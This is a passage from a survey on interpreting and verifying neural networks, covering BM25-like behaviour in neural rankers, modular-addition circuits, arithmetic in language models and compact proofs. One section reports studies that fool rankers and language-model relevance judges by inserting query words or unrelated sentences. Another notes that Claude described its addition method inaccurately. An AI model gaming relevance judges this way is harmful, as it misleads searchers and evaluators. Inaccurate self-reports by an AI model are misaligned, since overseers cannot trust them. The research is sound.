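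DistilBERT gave the higher score to the document with more query words in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 99 per cent for query likelihood, the classical formula used as a baseline. It agreed with the axiom that favours rarer query words in 51 per cent of cases, which is about chance. It almost always gave a duplicated document a lower score than the original, violating the property proved above (the paper gives both 0 and 6 per cent as the share of cases that satisfied it). Yet its ranking was about 40 per cent better than query likelihood's, as measured by nDCG.

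Some of these failures may come from the tests. Query likelihood provably lowers a document's score when someone adds non-query words, but it passed the test of that axiom only half the time, so the test pairs probably didn't isolate length well. Some of the axioms are also poor guides to relevance. Among pairs that included a relevant document, human judgments agreed with the axiom favouring more query words 91 per cent of the time, but with the axiom favouring query words that appear close together only 18 per cent of the time.

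Lu and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that BERT combines several heuristics, so testing the axioms one at a time makes it look less orderly than it is. This seems plausible, because two real documents that differ in how many times a query word appears usually differ in many other ways. But the explanation doesn't help someone who wants a guarantee, because a rule that holds only when everything else is equal applies to very few pairs of search results.

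*ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) avoided part of this problem by editing documents so that only one thing changed. Each result below is the share of pairs in which the ranker clearly preferred the first document minus the share in which it clearly preferred the second. A preference counts as clear if the difference in scores is at least as large as the typical gap between neighbouring results in that ranker's top ten. T5, like BERT, is an early transformer from Google.

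| First document compared with second | BM25 | BERT ranker | T5 ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| More query words, same length (real documents) | +1.00 | +0.54 | +0.52 |
| Same words in random order | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.72 |
| Relevant document plus a non-relevant sentence | −0.18 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| The query alone instead of the document | +0.99 | +0.98 | +0.67 |

The neural rankers favor query words, as BM25 does, but less reliably. Shuffling the text changes their scores, so they do more than count words. The result that fits BM25 least is that adding non-relevant sentences raised the neural rankers' scores more often than it lowered them. In the ranker that Lu's team traced, appending irrelevant sentences lowered the score on average. The choice of sentences may explain the difference, since MacAvaney's team took theirs from passages that a search had returned for the same query, so many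 were probably on topic.

More recent rerankers seem even further from BM25. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, Arat and Sefer (2026) had three language models rank 345 sets of eight related news articles by relevance. They measured agreement with BM25 by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones. It was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.33 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini. The models therefore ordered about 40, 34 and 30 per cent of article pairs differently from BM25, respectively. The test makes disagreement more likely, because all eight articles were about one story and the query was the first sentence of an editor's summary.

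They also compared GPT-5.4-mini with a six-layer model related to the ranker that Lu's team traced, using 123 standard search queries. Both did well, with 74 and 69 per cent of their top three passages relevant, respectively. But on average, their top threes shared only about one passage. Two rankers of similar quality can therefore follow different rules, and a guarantee for one would not cover the other.

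### Inserted words and irrelevant text

Tamber and Lin (2025) provide the most direct test of the BM25 account in *Illusions of Relevance*, because one of the rankers they attacked was the same 12-layer cross-encoder. They inserted query words into unrelated passages, or unrelated sentences into relevant ones, and checked where each altered passage ranked against 100 passages that BM25 had retrieved for the query.

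| Change | What BM25 implies | What the cross-encoder did |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the query into an unrelated passage | Large rise | Ranked it first in 2 to 13% of cases and in the top five in 15 to 37% |
| Insert it two or three times | Further rises, each smaller | Ranked it first in 22%, then 25%, up from 13% |
| Insert it at a different position | No change | First-place rate varied between 2 and 13% |
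| Insert an unrelated sentence into the ranker's top passage | Small drop | Kept it in the top five in 63 to 93% of cases and ranked it first in 0.4 to 7% |

Anyone who knew only that the ranker resembles BM25 could have predicted that inserting the query would work, and that repeating it would help less each time. An auditor could use this to test for that weakness directly. The account doesn't predict the large effect of position. BM25 also gives little weight to words such as "the" and "is", so the account doesn't explain why inserting the whole query worked about twice as often as inserting only its content words (13 against 6 per cent).

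Adding an unrelated sentence with no query words to a matching passage provably lowers the passage's BM25 score. MS MARCO passages average about 58 words, and adding a 15-word sentence to one that long would lower the BM25 factor for a word that occurs once from 1.00 to 0.90. A good passage should therefore stay near the top but rank below its unaltered version. The cross-encoder violated this property by sometimes ranking the altered passage first, and how often it did this also depended on where the sentence was inserted. A few of the inserted sentences may have contained a query word, but that wouldn't explain the effect of position.

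Language models that judge relevance, which many researchers now use in place of human assessors, have different weaknesses. Tamber and Lin found that GPT-4o rated at most 1 per cent of passages with inserted query words as highly relevant or better. But when they inserted unrelated sentences into relevant passages, it still gave the top grade, "perfectly relevant", in 31 to 56 per cent of cases. They also count the next grade down, "highly relevant", as a successful attack, which raises the rate to between 95 and 99 per cent. That seems too harsh, because the grading scale defines "highly relevant" to include answers hidden among extraneous information, so GPT-4o was arguably right to use that grade.

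Other judges are easier to fool with query words. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, inserted queries into passages made of random words. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26 per cent of these passages as perfectly relevant, even though its agreement with human assessors on ordinary passages was within the range of agreement between people. Across nine models and three prompts, judges that agreed better with people tended to make fewer such errors, but the relationship was loose (a correlation of −0.68).

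Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tried to separate the effects of word matching and meaning in four open models with three to eight billion parameters. They added one sentence to passages that both people and the model had rated non-relevant. When the sentence answered the query without using any of its words, most models gave middling grades and rarely the top one. When the sentence was the query itself, Gemma-3-4B rated most of the passages perfectly relevant, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B mostly resisted. The models' stated probabilities were little use as a warning, because in yes-or-no judgments they averaged over 95 per cent confidence even when the models were wrong. These models are all small or older, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. But because the models differed, an auditor can't assume from how well a model judges relevance that it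 is vulnerable to query words or safe from them.

### Editing the weight of unsafe words

The BM25 account might be more useful for changing the ranker than for predicting it. Lu and colleagues inserted words from a public list of obscene and offensive terms into documents and collected 17,537 cases in which the insertion significantly raised the score. They then edited the word's rarity number in the embedding matrix to make the word look very common. They counted the edit as a success if the document with the offensive word then ranked below the one without it.

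The edit succeeded in 80.4 per cent of cases. The nDCG was still 0.986, reported as a drop of 1.39 per cent, so the baseline must have been 1, presumably because the unedited ranker's own order was the reference. This is a good result for an edit that requires no retraining and changes one number per token. The edit would have been hard to find without knowing where the network stores word rarity.

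It also left about 3,400 failures. The same edit would never fail in BM25. A word with an IDF of zero adds nothing to the score but makes the document slightly longer, so the altered document would always rank below the original if it contained a query word. The difference between 80 and 100 per cent directly measures how much the ranker departs from the formula in these cases.

The starting point also departs from BM25, which never raises a document's score for a word that isn't in the query, and few ordinary web queries contain an offensive word. A soft term frequency could account for some of the 17,537 cases, where the word resembles a query word, but probably not all of them.

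The size of the edit raises another doubt. One of Lu and colleagues' scaling factors is 1,200, compared with at most 40 in their earlier experiment on word rarity. An edit that large may overwhelm everything else in the word's embedding and leave the network unable to tell which word it is. The edit would then work more like deleting the word than lowering its IDF, and its success would be weaker evidence that the ranker uses IDF as BM25 does.

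A search company that only wants to demote pages containing listed words could guarantee this more simply, with a few lines of code that run after the ranker and move every such page to the bottom. Anyone could check that code by reading it. The code would also demote pages that use the words harmlessly, which the edit may do less often. The edit is better suited to gentle adjustments, where an 80 per cent success rate is acceptable.

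### Gender sensitivity

Auditors often care about properties that have little to do with term matching. For a query such as "how to become CEO", a ranker should presumably give the same score to two documents that differ only in whether they refer to men or women. This is one of the few requirements on a ranker that people can state exactly. BM25 meets it whenever the swapped words are not in the query and the document length stays the same, because BM25 sums only over the words in the query.

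In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (August 2026), Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff tested five retrievers on 118 gender-neutral queries, using male, female and neutral versions of the documents. Unlike the cross-encoder, these retrievers encode the query and the document separately. Gendered versions tended to score lower than neutral ones, and female versions lower than male ones. In most models, the researchers traced the signal from the embeddings to a small number of late attention heads.

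Those heads also carry term-matching signals. Ablating them reduced the gender differences overall, but not for the document pairs with the largest differences between a gendered and a neutral version. In those pairs, the neutral word (such as "partner") also appeared in the query, so the difference came at least partly from word matching. The researchers note that these heads resemble the scoring heads in the cross-encoder. If the resemblance holds, someone could correctly describe a head as part of a BM25-like circuit and still miss that it treats men and women differently.

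The soft term frequency depends on word similarities that the network learned from text, and the BM25 formula doesn't constrain them. The ranker could therefore count "men" as a closer match than "women" for a query about chief executives. To find out whether it does, an auditor would have to measure those similarities or test the ranker on a "men" version and a "women" version of each document.

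The researchers also tried to correct the behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the retrievers' internal values, using a sample of 100 documents. Adding it to the embeddings shrank the difference between male and female versions whichever gender they tried to favour, so the vector may have acted partly as noise. Adding it to the late heads shifted the preference towards one gender or the other as intended. They warn that this could also disturb term matching, which the same heads carry out. They measured the change in scores but not the effect on ranking quality.

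## When do networks learn an algorithm people already know?

The ranker that Lu and colleagues traced learned something close to a formula that engineers had designed for the same job. Other networks learn a procedure that nobody designed for the task, but that researchers can describe compactly after analyzing the network. Still others learn many partial rules, each of which helps on some inputs, and no description of them is much shorter than the full list.

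The amount of work left for a verifier depends on which of these the network has learned. People have already proved properties of textbook formulas such as BM25. A newly described procedure is still a short program, so a verifier can prove things about it. If the network has learned thousands of partial rules, there is no simple program to compare it with, and a proof would probably have to deal with the rules one by one.

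Most of the evidence on when networks do or don't learn a known algorithm comes from small networks trained on arithmetic and other exact tasks. For these tasks, researchers can calculate the right answer to every input and have some idea which algorithms to look for.

### Modular addition as rotation

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 12 if the result is 12 or more. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer had learned to turn the numbers into angles and add the angles.

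On the clock, each hour is worth 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

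For x = 270° and y = 150°, the first identity gives 0 · (−0.87) − (−1) · 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) · (−0.87) + 0 · 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. On the clock, 2 gets the top score of 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, so a small error could change the answer. A second circle, on which each hour is worth 150°, widens the gap because 2 still scores 1 there while 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer a total of 2 and every other number at most 1.

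The network in the study added numbers modulo 113 and relied on five such circles. It had one layer and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each circle, explained 95 per cent of the variance in its scores. The researchers then deleted parts of the scores and measured the loss, a form of error that takes the network's confidence into account. Deleting any one circle's contribution clearly raised the loss. Deleting everything except the five circles' contributions lowered it by 70 per cent.

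This is much better evidence than anyone has for the ranker, since nobody has shown that the ranker would work as well using only the part of its scores that the fitted formula explains. But people can verify the modular addition network without knowing the algorithm, by trying all 12,769 inputs. The network is useful mainly as a test case for methods that people hope to apply to networks with too many inputs to try.

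It's less clear that this network learned an algorithm people already knew. The identities are centuries old, but few programmers would use them to add whole numbers, and the researchers worked out the procedure from the network's weights and internal values. The procedure fits better among those that people describe after a network has learned them.

### Different algorithms for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that a small change to a network's architecture can change the algorithm it learns. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with standard attention and another with attention fixed so that every position always got the same weight. Both learned the task perfectly, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that only the standard one added angles as described above, a method they call the Clock. The trigonometric identities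 require multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and constant attention provides no easy way to do that.

The network with constant attention averaged the two points instead. On the 12-hour clock, the average of the points for 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre to the edge, at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is 2 o'clock again. The averages of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on a single line through the centre. The network can find the right line using absolute values, each of which takes only two ReLUs, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza, because it divides the inside of the circle into slices.

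The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle cancel out, so the average of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the scores show the same thing, with w as the angle for one step:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but the extra factor in the Pizza formula falls to about 0.03 for the pairs that come closest. The network compensates by using several circles, each with different pairs nearly opposite. When the researchers kept only one circle in its embeddings, it got 33 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91 per cent. Any bound on this network's errors would need to account for the extra factor, because a residual error too small to affect the Clock could change the Pizza's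 answer.

The two formulas are also hard to tell apart by fit alone. For a single circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, but the Clock formula still explained 75 per cent, so a formula can evidently fit this well and still describe the wrong algorithm. The best formula for the ranker explains less, 67 per cent, although the tasks are very different.

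Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the learned attention the network could use, and found a sharp switch between the two methods. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched to the Clock. Many networks seemed to use neither. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left these for later work.

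Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed the distinction in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. In both kinds, the first layer of ReLUs received averaged points, as in the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks share one abstract method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Each neuron (a single unit in an MLP) responds to a group of candidate answers, and the right answer is the one the groups have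 in common.

This may well be a better description of what the networks share, but it's too abstract to support a guarantee. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in each of their two networks, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Whatever the methods are called, a bound on the errors would have to account for this.

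### Shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar inputs

An automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. A light switch is an automaton with two states if the symbols are "flip" and "do nothing". The obvious way to find its final position is to follow the symbols one by one, but a transformer with a few layers can't do this for a long series.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that transformers can still compute the exact answer with far fewer layers than there are instructions. One method that works for every automaton combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so that 100 instructions take about seven rounds. For the light switch, an even shorter method is to count the flips and check whether the total is odd or even.

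They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random series of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best network got over 99 per cent of the states right on new series of the same kind. The networks did worse on other kinds of series. About half the symbols in the training data for the light switch were flips, and accuracy fell as the proportion in the test series moved away from half. The errors depended on the number of flips, as one would expect if the network was counting them. When each of 100 symbols has a 50 per cent chance of being a flip, the chance of 80 or more flips is less than one in a billion. The networks were trained on at most a million series, so their training data almost certainly included none with 80 flips from which they could learn whether 80 is odd or even.

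Accuracy also dropped sharply on series longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which process the symbols one at a time, had perfect accuracy on both tests. So did transformers trained to output each intermediate state and to attend mainly to recent positions.

An auditor could easily misread such a network. Counting the flips and checking whether the count is odd is a correct algorithm for series of any length, and a proof about it covers every input. But if the network has learned to tell odd from even only for familiar counts, the proof doesn't apply to the network. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal this, because test data that resembles the training data almost never contains an unfamiliar count. Liu and colleagues did not fully trace these networks, so the counting explanation rests mainly on where the errors occurred.

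### How language models add

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about arithmetic in large language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models with up to 70 billion parameters, using only short prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", that the model answered correctly. Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for these MLPs to produce the right answers.

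Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the two input numbers is in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to such a pattern, although they required only a 60 per cent overlap. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

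In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about three mid-sized models. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a helix, a shape like a spring. The point's distance along the helix reflects the number's size, and its angle repeats at regular intervals, as on a clock. Interventions showed that the models rely on the helix to add and subtract. They propose that the models add by the Clock method.

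*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a third account, tracing how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the answer was near 92. A parallel path used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together these results give 95.

These accounts seem to describe different parts of a similar calculation. Neurons that respond to a range of results can supply a rough estimate, and a circle with ten positions can supply the last digit. For example, 6 and 9 become 216° and 324°, which add up to a full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate only has to be accurate to within about 5 to identify the full answer. An apparently separate rule in one neuron may therefore be a reading from a circle that many neurons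 share. Nikankin and colleagues accept earlier evidence that models use periodic features of numbers, but regard these features as one part of a more complex mechanism.

The accounts conflict on whether the parts add up to a general method. If a model adds by rotation, it should be about equally accurate on all pairs of numbers of similar size. If it relies on a collection of rules, it should fail on pairs that too few rules cover. The prompts Nikankin and colleagues used to find their circuit can't settle this, because the researchers had excluded those the model got wrong. Errors might be more informative. For example, a bad estimate combined with the right last digit would give an answer that is off by exactly ten.

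When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers had traced a different method. Claude had presumably learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, and had separately learned to do sums by being trained to predict the answers. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of which algorithm it uses.

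### Turning transformers into programs

The researchers who found the Clock had to work out by hand what the network was doing. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a family of programming languages whose instructions mirror the operations of a transformer. One instruction selects positions in the text, another averages information from them, and a third transforms each position separately.

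The method first rewrites a trained network as a RASP program that computes the same outputs. This is possible if a simple linear step can replace the rescaling that transformers apply in each layer. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the resulting program had 16,201,616 lines. The method then deletes lines that have little effect on the output and, where it can, replaces learned tables of numbers with simple operations such as "select the same character". For this network, that left three lines, which work out how often each character occurs and output the most frequent one.

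Huang and colleagues applied the method to small transformers, each trained on a single task with strings of up to 50 symbols. They tested whether each network also worked on strings of 51 to 150 symbols. They counted a decompilation as successful if the short program matched the network's predictions on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

| Type of task | Decompiled, if the network handled longer strings | Decompiled, if it did not |
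|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

People had predicted some of the programs. To copy a string without repeated symbols, the network finds where the current symbol appeared in the original and outputs the symbol that followed it. For brackets nested up to four deep, it compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets and allows the string to end only when they are equal.

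The link between handling longer strings and being easy to decompile is probably weaker than the table suggests. The researchers measured agreement on strings of up to 150 symbols, so the program had to reproduce any mistakes the network made on long strings. When they used only strings of the training length, they could decompile some, but not all, of the networks that had failed. The 90 per cent threshold is reasonable for testing whether someone has recognised the algorithm, but it is too low for verification because it allows the program to disagree with the network on one input in ten.

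### Structures that recur across networks

If separately trained networks end up with the same internal structure, that structure probably reflects the task rather than the accidents of one training run. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looked for such structures with a method that finds directions along which a network's internal values vary a lot and affect the output. A small set of these directions counts as an "algorithmic core" if the network still works with only those directions and fails without them.

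The first experiment used three one-layer transformers that had learned to predict sequences made up of four symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each had a core of 3 dimensions out of 64. The three cores carried nearly the same information in different coordinates, with correlations of about 0.99. They were similar mostly because all three networks had solved the same task. Four points that don't lie in one plane span exactly three dimensions, so almost any network that represents the four symbols separately will have a core like this.

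A second experiment used three transformers that added modulo 53. It is more informative because a network could have memorised its training examples instead of learning an algorithm. The method found rotations in all three networks without being set up to look for circles, although the networks used different circles.

Schiffman also studied six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction largely controlled whether the model used a singular or a plural verb. Flipping it after "The key next to the cabinets" reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The models also placed sentences in a similar order along this direction, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. This is good evidence that they represent grammatical number in a similar way. But the direction is a single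 variable, and finding it doesn't explain how a model works out which noun is the subject.

Models came closer to sharing a procedure on a harder task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Schiffman found cores at two positions in the text and fitted a linear map from the first to the second. On average, a map taken from one model predicted 60 per cent of how another model's second core responded to changes in the first, compared with 77 per cent for the model's own map. The overlap is substantial, but a good part of the response remains unexplained, and the result covers only one type of sentence.

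### What makes a known algorithm more likely

The structure of the task matters. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the arrangement of numbers in a circle as "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a very different kind of network, an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. That network also combined periodic features using trigonometric identities. A likely reason is that increasing either number by one always moves the answer one step around the circle, which is exactly how rotations behave. The arrangement isn't universal, though, because Zhong and colleagues found many networks without circles. Ranking has no comparable symmetry, and human relevance judgments don't follow an exact formula, so there's less reason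 to expect a ranker to learn BM25 exactly.

A network's architecture affects which algorithm it learns and how complicated its version is. McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every available circle (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding learned embeddings or another layer reduces the number to roughly the logarithm of the modulus. A proof about the simpler architecture might therefore have to handle more terms.

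Regularisation has mixed effects. Weight decay, a common form of it, shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied first memorised its training examples, and only learned to add other pairs after about 10,000 passes through the data. Their networks never learned to do this without weight decay or some other regularisation. But Schiffman found that continuing to train with weight decay, from 2,000 to 20,000 passes, expanded the core from about 15 dimensions to 50, as the networks spread the calculation over nearly all 26 available circles. Weight decay favours spreading because it in effect penalises the sum of the squared weights. Ten circles contributing 1 each add 10 to the penalty, whereas a single circle contributing 10 adds 100. Turning weight decay off once the networks had learned to add kept the core small. This spreading doesn't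 seem inevitable, since Nanda's network still used only 5 of its 56 available circles after 40,000 passes. The two studies used different moduli and numbers of layers, so it's unclear what explains the difference.

The networks in the study by Nanda and colleagues learned to add without the long delay when they had enough examples. The light-switch experiments suggest that the variety of examples also matters, since a network may learn a general method only for the intermediate values it has seen. It is unclear how this applies to arithmetic in language models, because the studies of those models did not test whether training on different sums would have led to a more general method.

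The most practical way to check whether a network has learned a known algorithm is to test it on inputs longer than those it was trained on, because an auditor can do this without examining the network's internals. A network that fails has not learned the full algorithm, whatever its circuits look like. Success is weaker evidence that a network has learned the algorithm. Huang and colleagues could not decompile 5 of the 22 networks that handled longer strings, and they tested strings of at most 150 symbols, so even the networks that passed may fail on longer ones.

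## Does knowing the algorithm make a proof about the network shorter?

Researchers can measure whether recognising an algorithm helps by proving the same kind of fact about a network in several ways, using different amounts of their understanding, and comparing the proofs' lengths. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Understanding the networks made the proofs millions of times shorter, but the shorter proofs guaranteed less.

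### Finding the largest of four numbers

Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and gives a score to each of the 64 possible answers. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points. On average, the networks got 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs right.

In the algorithm's first step, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one lower. In the second, it copies the numbers into the output in proportion to the attention each receives. If the input is 12, 41, 30 and 7, then 41 gets about 800,000 times as much attention as 30, and copying puts its score roughly 22 points above the others. Inputs are harder when the second-largest number is close to the largest and occurs more than once. If the input is 40, 41, 40 and 40, then 41 gets only 53 per cent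 of the attention, and copying puts its score about 1.5 points above that of 40. The last number in the input also affects the scores without going through the head, typically by about 2.5 points, which could be enough to change the answer.

A compact proof about such a network has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this architecture. The second is a record of running that program on the weights of one network. The second part makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

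The program has to account for any parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. The researchers in effect set those parts to the values that would do the most damage, whereas an ordinary ablation would replace them with zeros or averages. They count an input as correct only if the network would still get it right.

If the argument is correct and allows for rounding errors, a mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the argument covers every possible set of weights. Someone who misidentified the algorithm would get a low but true bound on the network's accuracy. None of the evidence for BM25 in the ranker has this safeguard.

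### What the shorter proofs give up

The most direct proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) inputs, without using the algorithm. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion) and gives the exact accuracy. Adding a fifth number to each input would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

A much shorter proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because the head's output is a weighted average of what the individual numbers contribute. If the network is right when 41 and 7 appear with only 12s, and when they appear with only 30s, it must be right when they appear with one of each. The program also assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because these networks almost ignore order. Gross and colleagues call this proof "cubic" because the computation it needs grows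 with the cube of the number of possible values.

The "sub-cubic" proofs use the algorithm as well. Since attention depends mainly on size, the program can treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and check only the worst case. It can also handle the last number's direct effect separately, by assuming the most damaging last number every time. These are the average results for the 151 networks:

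| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with the most simplifications | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the structure the proof relies on. Brute force leaves 2³⁰ values, because there are 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer values unexplained, which supports the idea that understanding a network and shortening proofs about it go together.

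However, most of the reduction in proof length doesn't depend on the algorithm. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and it relies on the architecture and the fact that order doesn't matter. It would work as well for a network whose head attended more to smaller numbers. Adding the fact that larger numbers get more attention shortens the proof by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points.

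That comparison would look better for the algorithm if there were more possible values. If there were as many values as tokens in the ranker's vocabulary (30,522), a proof whose length grows with the square of the vocabulary could be about 30,000 times shorter than one whose length grows with the cube. But the proofs by Gross and colleagues work only for a single layer without an MLP, and the ranker has 12 layers, each with an MLP.

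The proofs with the most simplifications don't require less computation overall at this size, even though they guarantee only 28 per cent. They simplify the treatment of attention and of the last number's direct effect, but the researchers found no short way to check the copying step. They think this is partly because they don't understand how the head's matrices copy numbers. Knowing that the head copies numbers wasn't enough to shorten that part of the proof without also knowing how it does so.

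A good part of the guarantee also comes from careful algebra. Suppose the margin between the right answer and a wrong one is the sum of two parts, both of which depend on the largest number. For one largest number, the first part is 10 and the second lies between −1 and 1. For another, the first part is 0 and the second lies between 9 and 11. The margin is never below 9, but a program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 and −1, so it can guarantee only −1. If the program first moves the average of the second part (0 in one case and 10 in the other) into the first part, the worst cases become 10 and −1, so it can guarantee 9. Without this trick, the sub-cubic guarantee drops from 70 to 35 per cent. Knowing the algorithm still helps in applying the trick, because it suggests which quantities hardly vary.

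### Why unexplained errors matter so much

The attention these networks give a number depends almost entirely on the number's size. The full pattern is a table with one entry for each pair of last number and attended number. Its main component, which reflects size, is about 600 times as large as the next. Some of the proofs keep only the main component and assume the worst case for the rest.

This simplification is more faithful to some of the 151 networks than to others. In networks where the main component was more dominant, proofs of the same type tended to guarantee more. For the type with the clearest trend, the dominance of the main component explained about 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee. This suggests that a tighter bound indicates a more faithful explanation, although other differences between the networks evidently matter too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating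 Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to compare explanations because the bound reflects how accurate an explanation is and the length of the proof reflects how simple it is.

Errors do much more damage when they pass through several steps. The attention table is the product of four matrices, and simplifying the finished table introduces only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the individual matrices before multiplying them, the worst-case error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

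A proof's error bound can grow much faster than the typical error. Suppose each value in a layer is the sum of 100 values from the previous layer, each multiplied by either 0.1 or −0.1, and every incoming value has an error of size e. If the signs of the errors are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel, and the error in the sum is typically about 0.1 · √100 · e = e. But a proof that contains no information about the signs has to allow for every error pushing the sum in the same direction, which gives 0.1 · 100 · e = 10e. After five such layers, the worst-case error is 100,000e, while the typical error is still about e.

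Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors cancel, but a compact proof is meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short, understandable reason for the cancellation exists. If they are right, correctly identifying the main algorithm in a deep network may not be enough to prove much about the network without a lot of computation, because the difficulty lies in the parts that the algorithm doesn't describe.

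### An MLP that approximates an integral

The networks in that study had no MLPs, which do much of the computation in most transformers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended compact proofs to the MLP in a network that adds modulo 59 by the Pizza method. In this method, the MLP must double the angle of the averaged point. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that it does, but only by running it on every input.

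Yip and colleagues explained how the doubling works. Each of the 512 neurons responds most strongly to one angle φ and pushes the output towards the angle 2φ. The neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions is like adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, the usual way to approximate an integral. With s for the averaged angle and t for the angle of a candidate answer, the integral over a full turn is

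∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) · cos(2φ − t) dφ = (2/3) · cos(2s − t)

The right-hand side is largest when t equals 2s, which is the right answer.

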